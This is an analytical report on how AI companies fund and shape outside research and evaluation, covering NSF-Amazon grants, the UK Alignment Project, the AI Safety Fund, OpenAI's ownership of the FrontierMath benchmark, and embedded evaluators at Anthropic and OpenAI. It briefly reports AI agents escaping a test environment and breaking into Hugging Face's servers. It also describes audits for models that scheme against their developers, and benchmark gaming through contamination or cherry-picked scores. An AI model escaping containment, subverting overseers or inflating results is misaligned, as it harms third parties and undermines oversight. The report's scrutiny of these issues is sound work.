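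Amazon had more influence after selection. Each project had separate agreements with NSF and Amazon, and each funder managed its own at its discretion. Amazon could require reports, as well as phone calls and on-site reviews that NSF could choose to attend. Researchers had to keep confidential information out of these exchanges, and NSF did not pass on the reports it received. But the call for proposals set no rule for what would happen to a project if Amazon ended its agreement early, which might have worried a researcher with an unwelcome result.

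The terms on results were fairly good for the public and very good for Amazon. Researchers had to publish all their results promptly, so Amazon had no right to block them. Researchers could hold back data and software only long enough to file for a patent. They had to release their code under licences such as BSD or Apache, which let companies use it in closed products. The call ruled out licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. NSF and Amazon also received a free, worldwide licence to anything the researchers invented, and they could pass that licence on to others.

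The programme's aims give more reason for suspicion than its peer review does. The call, which carried both logos, was for AI systems that are "readily accepted and deployed". Projects had to show "computational innovation", and NSF expected each lead researcher to have expertise in computer science. These terms would suit a proposal to make a hiring algorithm fairer, but a legal scholar who wanted to ask whether employers should use such algorithms at all would have struggled to lead a project.

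Amazon may not be responsible for this slant, since NSF's computing directorate might have written much the same call for proposals on its own. The listed topics also included accountability and ways to detect bias in systems already in use, so a proposal to audit a commercial product could have qualified.

### Benkler's objection and NSF's reply

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, attacked the programme in a *Nature* comment in May 2019. The Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019) excerpts the comment. In the fuller text reposted by the Michael Dukakis Institute, he argues that NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its review process and weakening public research as a counterweight to industry research. He puts the $7.6 million at 0.03% of Amazon's research and development spending in 2018, so the company was getting NSF's good name cheaply. Amazon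 probably spent even less, because the project budgets covered both funders' shares.

Benkler accepts that Amazon had no say in the peer review, but he objects that the company kept "contractual, technical and organizational means" to promote the projects that suited it. He doesn't list these means, but the call for proposals contains possible examples. Amazon could review projects under its own agreements, offer researchers software and computing, and host their students as interns. One of the two yearly project meetings took place in Seattle, Amazon's home city. Researchers could turn down the software, and Amazon's staff could advise a project only with the researchers' consent.

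The trade publication AIwire added NSF's emailed response to its article *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019). In the email, NSF repeated that Amazon would not select proposals and pointed out that anyone could use the results. It also argued that such partnerships bring real-world problems to university researchers and connect students with industry jobs. It did not mention the on-site reviews or the patent licence.

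This is a good answer to the claim that Amazon would pick the winners, but Benkler had not claimed that. NSF also counted the connection to industry jobs as a benefit, but a critic could see it as a source of influence, because a student who hopes to work at Amazon has a reason not to embarrass the company.

The main disagreement is about what would have happened without Amazon. If its money added to what NSF would have spent anyway, the public got more fairness research under reasonable terms. If it allowed the government to spend less, the public lost some research that was independent of the industry. The programme's budget can't show which happened. Benkler proposed that governments require companies to share data in protected databases, which publicly funded researchers could use. That would also make researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill for access. The academics who refused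 Meta's money were still dependent in this way.

### Did any grantee study Amazon's products?

Public summaries of the grants funded by NSF and Amazon don't settle whether the research is independent of Amazon. NSF announced the first ten recipients in March 2020, according to the Computing Community Consortium. The second round included projects on hiring, medicine, education and criminal justice, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The 13 projects described in Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* included work on making speech recognition more accessible.

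Speech recognition matters to Amazon, which sells the voice assistant Alexa. But researchers can improve the technology for people with speech impairments without testing whether Alexa recognizes their speech less accurately than rival assistants do.

Someone could fairly easily find out how many grantees tested an Amazon product by name. NSF required every grantee to write a report for the public on the project's outcomes, and promised to post each one exactly as submitted. Someone could search these reports and the resulting papers, then do the same for fairness projects that NSF funded alone, because academics may rarely test named products regardless of who funds them.

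Amazon's share of the money is harder to trace. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that its list of awards includes only NSF's portion of each budget. Researchers had to acknowledge both funders in their publications, so readers could at least see that Amazon had helped fund the work. The last call closed in August 2021, and NSF has since archived it.

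### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million, as the institute announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the total and almost half of the £12 million that the institute added that month. The announcements don't include amounts for the other companies, so outsiders can't calculate the companies' combined share, which could be well above a fifth. Some of the support is in kind. The UK government's listing for the first call, *The Alignment Project*, offered researchers dedicated computing from Amazon Web Services, and the project's website also mentions credits for using AI models.

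The other backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, UK research agencies, philanthropists and investors. With so many funders, the project depends less on any one company than NSF's programme did on Amazon.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted teams improve their proposals, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full versions. Sixty succeeded, which was less than 8% of all applications but 59% of those shortlisted. Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, for which the published timetable allowed one week.

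### Missing rules and overlapping roles

NSF stated in writing that Amazon would have no part in selecting projects. The Alignment Project's main public pages contain no such promise about its company funders, and no conflict-of-interest or recusal rules for its advisers and reviewers. The guidance for applicants or the grant contracts may include these, but the institute should put them where the public can easily find them.

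Some of the wording suggests that funders have a say in particular cases. According to the listing for the first call, the "coalition partners" might consider projects above £1 million, and for-profit applicants would face extra terms set by the funders. This doesn't mean that OpenAI or Anthropic chose any grants, since the partners might be government bodies and the extra terms might only concern intellectual property.

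Seven expert advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, according to the UK AI Security Institute. One is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The UK government's press release on OpenAI's contribution, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists him as an adviser but mentions only his university post. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, which competes with several of the funders but isn't one itself.

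Yoshua Bengio is an adviser, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. This conflict does not involve company money. The institute named him as LawZero's founder when it announced the grant, but did not say whether he had recused himself from the decision. The advisers may not see individual applications, in which case he would not have needed to.

A recusal rule could easily cover Bengio's case by requiring advisers to leave any discussion of their own organization's proposal. Kolter's case is harder because almost every topic in alignment affects OpenAI, so full recusal would leave him with almost nothing to advise on. The institute could limit him to scientific questions, exclude him from decisions about which topics to fund, and list his OpenAI role next to his university post. He has relevant expertise, and most people who know the field well have ties to the companies.

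Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had joined before applications closed. The institute announced OpenAI's contribution later, three months after its November 19, 2025 deadline for choosing the projects. If OpenAI pledged its money only after the projects were chosen, it could not have influenced the selection. But it might have seen the list before deciding to contribute, much as the alcohol companies heard about a trial before they funded it. The institute could show whether the pledge or the selection came first by publishing the date of each pledge.

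### What the grants are likely to favour

The Alignment Project's findings probably won't embarrass its funders often. One grant went to economists who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and another to physicists who want to make AI training more predictable. A company has little reason to suppress this kind of work and might use it.

The choice of topics is a more realistic concern. The project's two main questions are how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. AI companies want answers to both questions, and so does the public, which makes the project a reasonable use of public money. But neither question covers whether a company should build or release a particular system.

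The government may not push for that kind of research either. In the press release about OpenAI's funding, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and presented alignment research as a remedy. NSF and Amazon similarly hoped their projects would broaden acceptance of AI. In both AI programmes, the government and the companies want people to use the technology, so public money offsets the companies' interests less than the EPA's money did at the Health Effects Institute.

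Bias would be hard to detect from the list of grants alone. If 80 of the 800 applications dealt with topics that the funders disliked, and the institute treated them fairly, six would succeed on average at an acceptance rate of 7.5%. But about one time in seven, three or fewer would succeed by chance. An outsider who counted three could not tell whether these applicants had been unlucky or the selection process had halved their chances. The reviewers' scores would be more revealing, because they would show whether highly rated proposals on these topics failed more often than others with the same scores.

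### The second round

In February 2026 the institute promised to open applications for the next round that summer, and it gave the same timing on its page on priority research areas. By August it had replaced this on the project's main page with a notice that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to offer other academic grants. The institute gave no reason in the notice.

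A company may have pulled out, but it is also possible that the government changed its budget or that staff had enough to do with 60 new projects. Whatever the cause, the change affects the grantees' independence. A researcher whose grant is about to end now has to look for money elsewhere, and AI companies are an obvious source.

### Testing the companies that fund the grants

The AI Security Institute also tests models from the companies that contribute to its grants. In August and September 2026, about six months after OpenAI's contribution became public, the institute published unfavourable findings on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' contributions clearly did not prevent all criticism of their models.

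The reports are weaker evidence about what the institute might have left out, because outsiders can't tell whether testers softened a sentence, delayed a report or dropped a line of inquiry. Companies may also tolerate some criticism from a government tester because approval is worth more from one that sometimes withholds it.

We also can't learn much about the grants from the reports, because writing up a model test and choosing between research proposals are different tasks, perhaps done by different staff. The institute could be entirely honest about models and still prefer research that its funders find useful. Its testers could also be under pressure even if it awarded grants fairly.

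OpenAI probably has less leverage over the testers through its contribution than through its control of access to its models. The £5.6 million goes to outside researchers, so losing it would hurt the grant programme without cutting the testers' pay. Losing early access to OpenAI's models would stop some of the testers' work. The institute advertises its "priority access to top models" to job applicants, along with the senior staff it has hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees know where a company's tests are likely to be weak, but they may also have friends there or hope to go back.

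Still, taking the money means the companies can withdraw funding as well as model access. The institute could reduce this risk with little effort by negotiating grants and model access separately and keeping unpublished test results from its fundraisers. That would spare its managers the conflict that New America's chief executive faced over Google.

### The AI Safety Fund moves closer to its funders

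The Frontier Model Forum announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* named the Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, as its administrator. The fund was never fully separate from AI companies, because its advisory committee would include experts from them alongside independent experts.

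Under Meridian, the AI Safety Fund had some protections that the Alignment Project's public pages lack. Its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents described the fund as "independent of its funders" and promised that critical views of the funders would not disqualify a proposal. The biosecurity call repeated this promise and linked to a conflict-of-interest policy that applicants had to satisfy.

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund, so the Forum now decides who gets money to study AI developers' models. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, its members' fees pay for the Forum and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it. The six board members listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four of them work in policy or public affairs.

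The fund's first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, all of whom it had approached itself. In the second round, the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Applicants had submitted their proposals by early 2025, when Meridian still ran the fund, but the Forum made the awards that November. The announcement mentions a "rigorous review process" but doesn't identify which organization conducted it.

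The fund seems willing to support second-round projects whose results could worry a developer. Apollo Research is building tools to detect AI agents that scheme against their users, and a team at the University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. But none of the 11 project titles concerns how developers run their own safety tests or decide when to release a model. Two of the recipients, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had already produced biosecurity tests with the fund's support, so they have more reason than a first-time grantee to stay on good terms with it.

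In its first round, the fund paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed, and the call on AI agents had a similar limit. Researchers can often study such models without special permission, so a company has fewer ways to obstruct them. But these grants could not support tests of unreleased models, where a bad result could still delay a launch.

The two rounds account for about $9.2 million of the $12 million. The Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", according to its page on the fund. Who defines a project matters more when the project is narrow, and a board of company representatives now oversees that choice. Koivula and Tlaie proposed expanding this fund to pay for independent assessments of AI companies. Before anyone does that, the Forum would need to commit the money and then hand project selection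 back to an outside administrator.

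## OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures progress in AI. OpenAI paid for the problems, owned them and had most of the solutions, but few people knew this when the company announced its o3 model in December 2024 and advertised a record score on FrontierMath.

The public used FrontierMath, a math benchmark, much as it would use a safety test, to check a company's claims about its own model. For each problem, a model submits a short program that returns an exact answer, such as a whole number or a formula, and a computer checks it. Secrecy matters because, under this grading, a model that already knows the answer can score full marks without solving the problem.

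### From the launch to the apology

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Existing models could solve no more than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI could see the problems.

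In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The post reported that many contributors had not known who was paying. Epoch had made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems or put them in online editing tools, so many assumed that no AI company would get the answers. The post also pointed out that people often accept lower pay from a non-profit than from OpenAI. Other contributors might have refused to take part because they did not want to help a company build more capable models.

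Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply to the post. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's funding and access until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's fuller statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, says that Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had always let Epoch tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch told only some of them, so it was largely responsible for what the mathematicians didn't know.

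### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them all. Under the contract, Epoch can test any company's model on them and publish the results, which is good protection against suppression. But Epoch can't show the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

Epoch planned to test OpenAI's models on a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from every developer. Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that this set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that his team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

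OpenAI would still receive the questions in the holdout set. The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a real test would use problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. A company with the questions could hire mathematicians to solve them.

OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Several people who replied to the LessWrong post urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it and because companies sometimes train on test data without noticing.

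A promise not to train on the problems also leaves other uses open. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each able to solve 25% of such problems on average. On a test of 180 problems, chance typically moves a score by about 3 percentage points (√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 180) ≈ 0.032). If these chance differences are independent, the best of the ten versions will score about 30%. The company could release that version and advertise its score without having trained on the problems. It could also use the test throughout development to learn which training methods work. The score would then reflect a real improvement in mathematics, but some contributors hadn't agreed to this use.

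Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the problems had played no part in developing o3 or its predecessor, o1. His denial is plausible, since OpenAI had only had the problems for a few months. Besiroglu also pointed out that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests. But a company may want an accurate score for its engineers and still benefit from the publicity an inflated one brings, and nobody outside OpenAI could check McAleese's statement.

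### Secrecy, access and ownership

The affair involved three faults that need different remedies, though critics often treated it as a single scandal. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", according to Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. He also made the more useful demand that OpenAI explain its business arrangement with Epoch and say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly.

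Mathematicians could not make an informed choice about whether to take part in FrontierMath because OpenAI's funding was not disclosed in November. The delay also left six weeks in which readers could mistake the benchmark for one without company ties.

OpenAI could study hundreds of problems and solutions that Google and Anthropic couldn't see, so comparing the three companies' models might be unfair even if every reader knew about the funding.

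A tested company's ownership of a benchmark is a problem even if the company never looks at the answers. OpenAI can prevent Epoch from sharing the problems with an outside auditor or giving rivals the same access, so rivals have reason to distrust the test even if OpenAI has never misused this power.

### Epoch's lower score for o3

In April 2025 Epoch published its own test of o3, which scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, points out that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version in December and that the set of problems had changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have given the model better supporting software or more computing time. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's tests, so it could only suggest why the results differed.

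The new problems explain at most part of the gap between OpenAI's result and Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. A 25% score on 180 problems means about 45 solved. If all 180 were also in the larger set, a model that solved those 45 and failed every new problem would still score 45 ÷ 290, or about 16%. Differences in the model or the testing conditions probably contributed too.

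Testing conditions can greatly affect a model's score. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI's smaller o3-mini model solved 20% of the problems with eight tries at each, but 32% with access to a programming tool.

The gap is also poor evidence of contamination, in which a model learns from the test's problems or answers. OpenAI had most of Epoch's 290 problems, so if o3 had memorized the answers, it should have reproduced them in Epoch's test too, unless the memorization affected only the earlier version. The gap does show that a customer who bought o3 might not have got the performance OpenAI had advertised.

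### Scores on withheld problems

A contaminated model should do better on problems whose solutions its developer has than on equally hard problems in the same test whose solutions Epoch has withheld. Epoch has published this comparison for some later OpenAI models.

By then FrontierMath had four tiers of difficulty. The original problems made up Tiers 1–3, and OpenAI had paid for 50 harder ones, which made up Tier 4. Epoch made 12 problems public and used the other 338 for its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had access to all 290 of the scored questions in Tiers 1–3 but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 scored problems, and neither the questions nor the solutions for the other 20. Therefore only the Tier 4 holdout answers Romer's objection.

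The table combines those results with earlier ones from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solution | Solved where Epoch withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch found no evidence in GPT-5.2 Pro's results that OpenAI had fitted the model to the problems the company could see. Both models did much better on the Tier 4 problems withheld from OpenAI than on those it could see, the opposite of what memorized answers would produce.

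This comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for OpenAI, though. Having the solutions is unlikely to make a model worse, so the withheld Tier 4 problems are probably easier, and this could hide an advantage on the others. Scores for a rival's model, which has seen neither group, would help show whether there was one. If the rival solved 10% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the withheld ones, GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on the problems OpenAI has would look suspicious.

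In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 53 whose solutions were withheld. Epoch correctly calls this difference statistically insignificant, but with so few withheld solutions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 25 points, which is compatible with either no contamination or a sizeable amount. No holdout would detect whether a company had studied the style of the problems and trained its models on similar ones, because that would raise scores on both groups.

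### Disclosure since 2025

In a January 2025 statement, Epoch promised to tell contributors about company funding and access before they take part, and to make such agreements public without waiting for complaints. It now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access next to FrontierMath scores. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats this disclosure. Epoch also disclosed that xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement for that test and said it would publish all results, good or bad.

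Readers still can't tell how much Epoch AI depends on AI companies. Epoch's *Funders* gives the size of nearly every large donation, such as $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It also lists companies that paid for specific work, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but omits the amounts. Epoch says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a partner, but it doesn't call this a strict condition.

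These changes largely fix the problem of late disclosure. Refusing any contract that lets a sponsor delay an announcement would make Epoch's fix firmer. That rule belongs with wider disclosure standards for evaluators.

### The corrected version and who owns it

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on June 12. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

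OpenAI paid for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, which was probably the review behind this version of the benchmark. OpenAI thus seems to have funded work that decided which answers count as correct on a test of its own models. Even an honest audit could favour OpenAI, because a company with the solutions can see where its model lost points to a faulty answer, and rivals without the solutions can't.

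An earlier correction raised a similar concern. In January 2026 Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems after finding errors in them while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, and only OpenAI models gained points. Epoch had also applied the first correction to earlier answers from other companies' models, and for the second problem it had retested every model with a score above 10%. Still, errors are easier to find when someone is already examining a model's answers closely.

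The June results contain no obvious sign of favouritism. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the scores rose and the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, so OpenAI's ownership didn't stop Epoch from publishing a rival's lead.

The errors could also provide a better test for contamination. On problems where the old answer was wrong, a model that had memorized the solution would have given the same wrong answer, while one that solved the problem correctly would have been marked wrong. Epoch could search its records for these matching wrong answers and compare OpenAI's models with others. A few matches would prove little, since a model can make the same mistake as a mathematician, but a large excess among OpenAI's models would be hard to explain without contamination.

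Withholding some of the problems has made access less unequal, but OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected version. Epoch hasn't announced any change in ownership. OpenAI has continued to advertise its models with FrontierMath scores, including 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on Tiers 1–3.

Epoch's newer collection, Open Problems, avoids some of this by using questions that mathematicians haven't solved, so a sponsor can't have the answers in advance. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, funded the pilot. OpenAI later paid for work on a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Companies can pay to use the verifiers, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* promises access on uniform terms and never exclusively to one organization.

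That design works only when a computer can check answers to questions that nobody has solved yet. Tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon often need secret questions and expert graders. A company that pays for such a test could agree in the contract that the evaluator owns the questions and that the company sees only the scores until the evaluator retires the questions.

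## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI could run the test itself. Outsiders can't as easily check whether a model misbehaved during training or whether staff followed the company's safety rules, because the evidence is inside the company. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies with access to their internal systems.

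### From the September pledges to the contracts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They initially had two days on site but ended up with six, according to Mother Jones. METR published their findings in late August.

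On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and for outside evaluators inside the leading companies. He named METR as a suitable evaluator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators there "employee-like access".

The pledges did not specify who would control publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On October 14 METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16.

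### METR's money and its earlier terms

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most advanced models. Without that rule, METR could still take money from people with a stake in its findings, such as employees who own shares in a company it evaluates.

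By August 14, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. This money is promised and not yet received, but METR can probably risk offending a company more easily than most small non-profits can. One of its donors is the UK's AI Security Institute, whose grant fund takes money from AI companies. METR doesn't say which of the institute's budgets its support came from.

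METR accepts significant free tokens for using the companies' models, and relies on them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company cut off the tokens, METR could pay to use its released models but couldn't buy access to unreleased ones.

Some of METR's earlier agreements gave companies a lot of control. In June, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR disclosed this at the top of the summary, so readers knew OpenAI had power over the text but not whether it had used that power.

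A pilot in the spring had no such approval step. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent participating companies a draft a week before publication only to notify them. The companies could still redact information, and they had a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without the public finding out. If a company could leave after seeing its results, the pilot would share a weakness with drug research, where failed trials often went unpublished.

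METR is unusually frank about how the pilot affected its judgment. It writes that it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on strong working relationships with companies. It also left out some unflattering claims, though some of these may have been too minor or uncertain to print anyway. But METR took no fee, so its caution is good evidence that a company can influence an evaluator through access alone.

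### The terms side by side

| | METR at Anthropic (October) | The four organizations at OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors, with office space and hardware from Anthropic | METR's donors for METR, unclear for the others |
| Who picks the staff | Anthropic chose METR, which has six employees there | OpenAI chose the organizations and in many cases approves each team member |
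| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Selected models, data and documents for an agreed task |
| Whom they may question | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR | Mostly people OpenAI has approved |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, within narrow categories | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| What they may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without approval | Findings on the agreed task, after redactions |

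Anthropic's terms for METR are clearly the more generous. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic chose METR voluntarily, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

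It is unclear whether Anthropic's terms let METR see customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The later version of the Reuters story describes these as off limits to METR, while an earlier version on CNA lists them among the things Anthropic may redact. The difference matters because an evaluator can take into account evidence it has seen, even if the public never sees it.

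Only METR has these terms, which are the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and don't need approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has less freedom to publish than METR and is also less financially independent, because it has had grants from the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic helps pay for.

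The team's small size is another limit. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, so that some things go unreviewed. His point holds even though he works for a security company. But a team with broad access can at least decide for itself what to leave out.

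### Four narrower tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI gave each organization a separate task. Its announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length on thezvi, describes them as follows.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful actions. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did in training and the output of OpenAI's monitoring. METR sets its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. They have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover monitoring, but not on its scope.

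Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will test four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Tough tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

If all six people work full time, that is roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

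Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would learn how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works), will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This arrangement may be very useful to OpenAI, but it makes Goodfire look more like a contractor than an assessor, and a team that helps fix a training run is poorly placed to judge whether the run was safe.

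### Which of the four are paid

METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The positions of the other three on payment are unclear.

The public accounts of OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire cover access and publication but not money. OpenAI's general policy, set out a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), suggests that payment is possible. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates assessors with funding or subsidized computing and never ties payment to favourable results. This is weak evidence about the 2026 contracts, which may have different terms.

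Apollo has also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helps finance. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing the offer is a sign of independence, but a takeover target may have other reasons to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the amount and type of support it gives each organization. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI pays assessors through a common pool like the one Koivula and Tlaie proposed, so any assessor that receives a fee has the usual financial incentive to seek another contract from the company it assesses.

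### Approved interviews and official statements

The limits on Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff drew the most specific criticism. OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In her experience, employees point out what evaluators have missed.

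A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the list matters. Suppose 200 people work on a model and 10 of them know about a serious problem. If assessors interview 15 people at random, they have about a 55% chance of reaching at least one of the 10. If OpenAI leaves those 10 off the list, even innocently, the chance is zero. Letting staff contact assessors privately would solve this with less effort than extra interviews, since any one of the 10 could come forward.

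Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This reasonably protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager skipped a safety check, and Apollo can't access the records that would prove it, Apollo needs confirmation from the company it is assessing. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That is a real safeguard, but readers may never learn what the engineer said.

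The rule on redactions is better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers are able to judge. OpenAI can also withhold information from the team in the first place on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones. (Its parent organization has sued OpenAI over copyright.)

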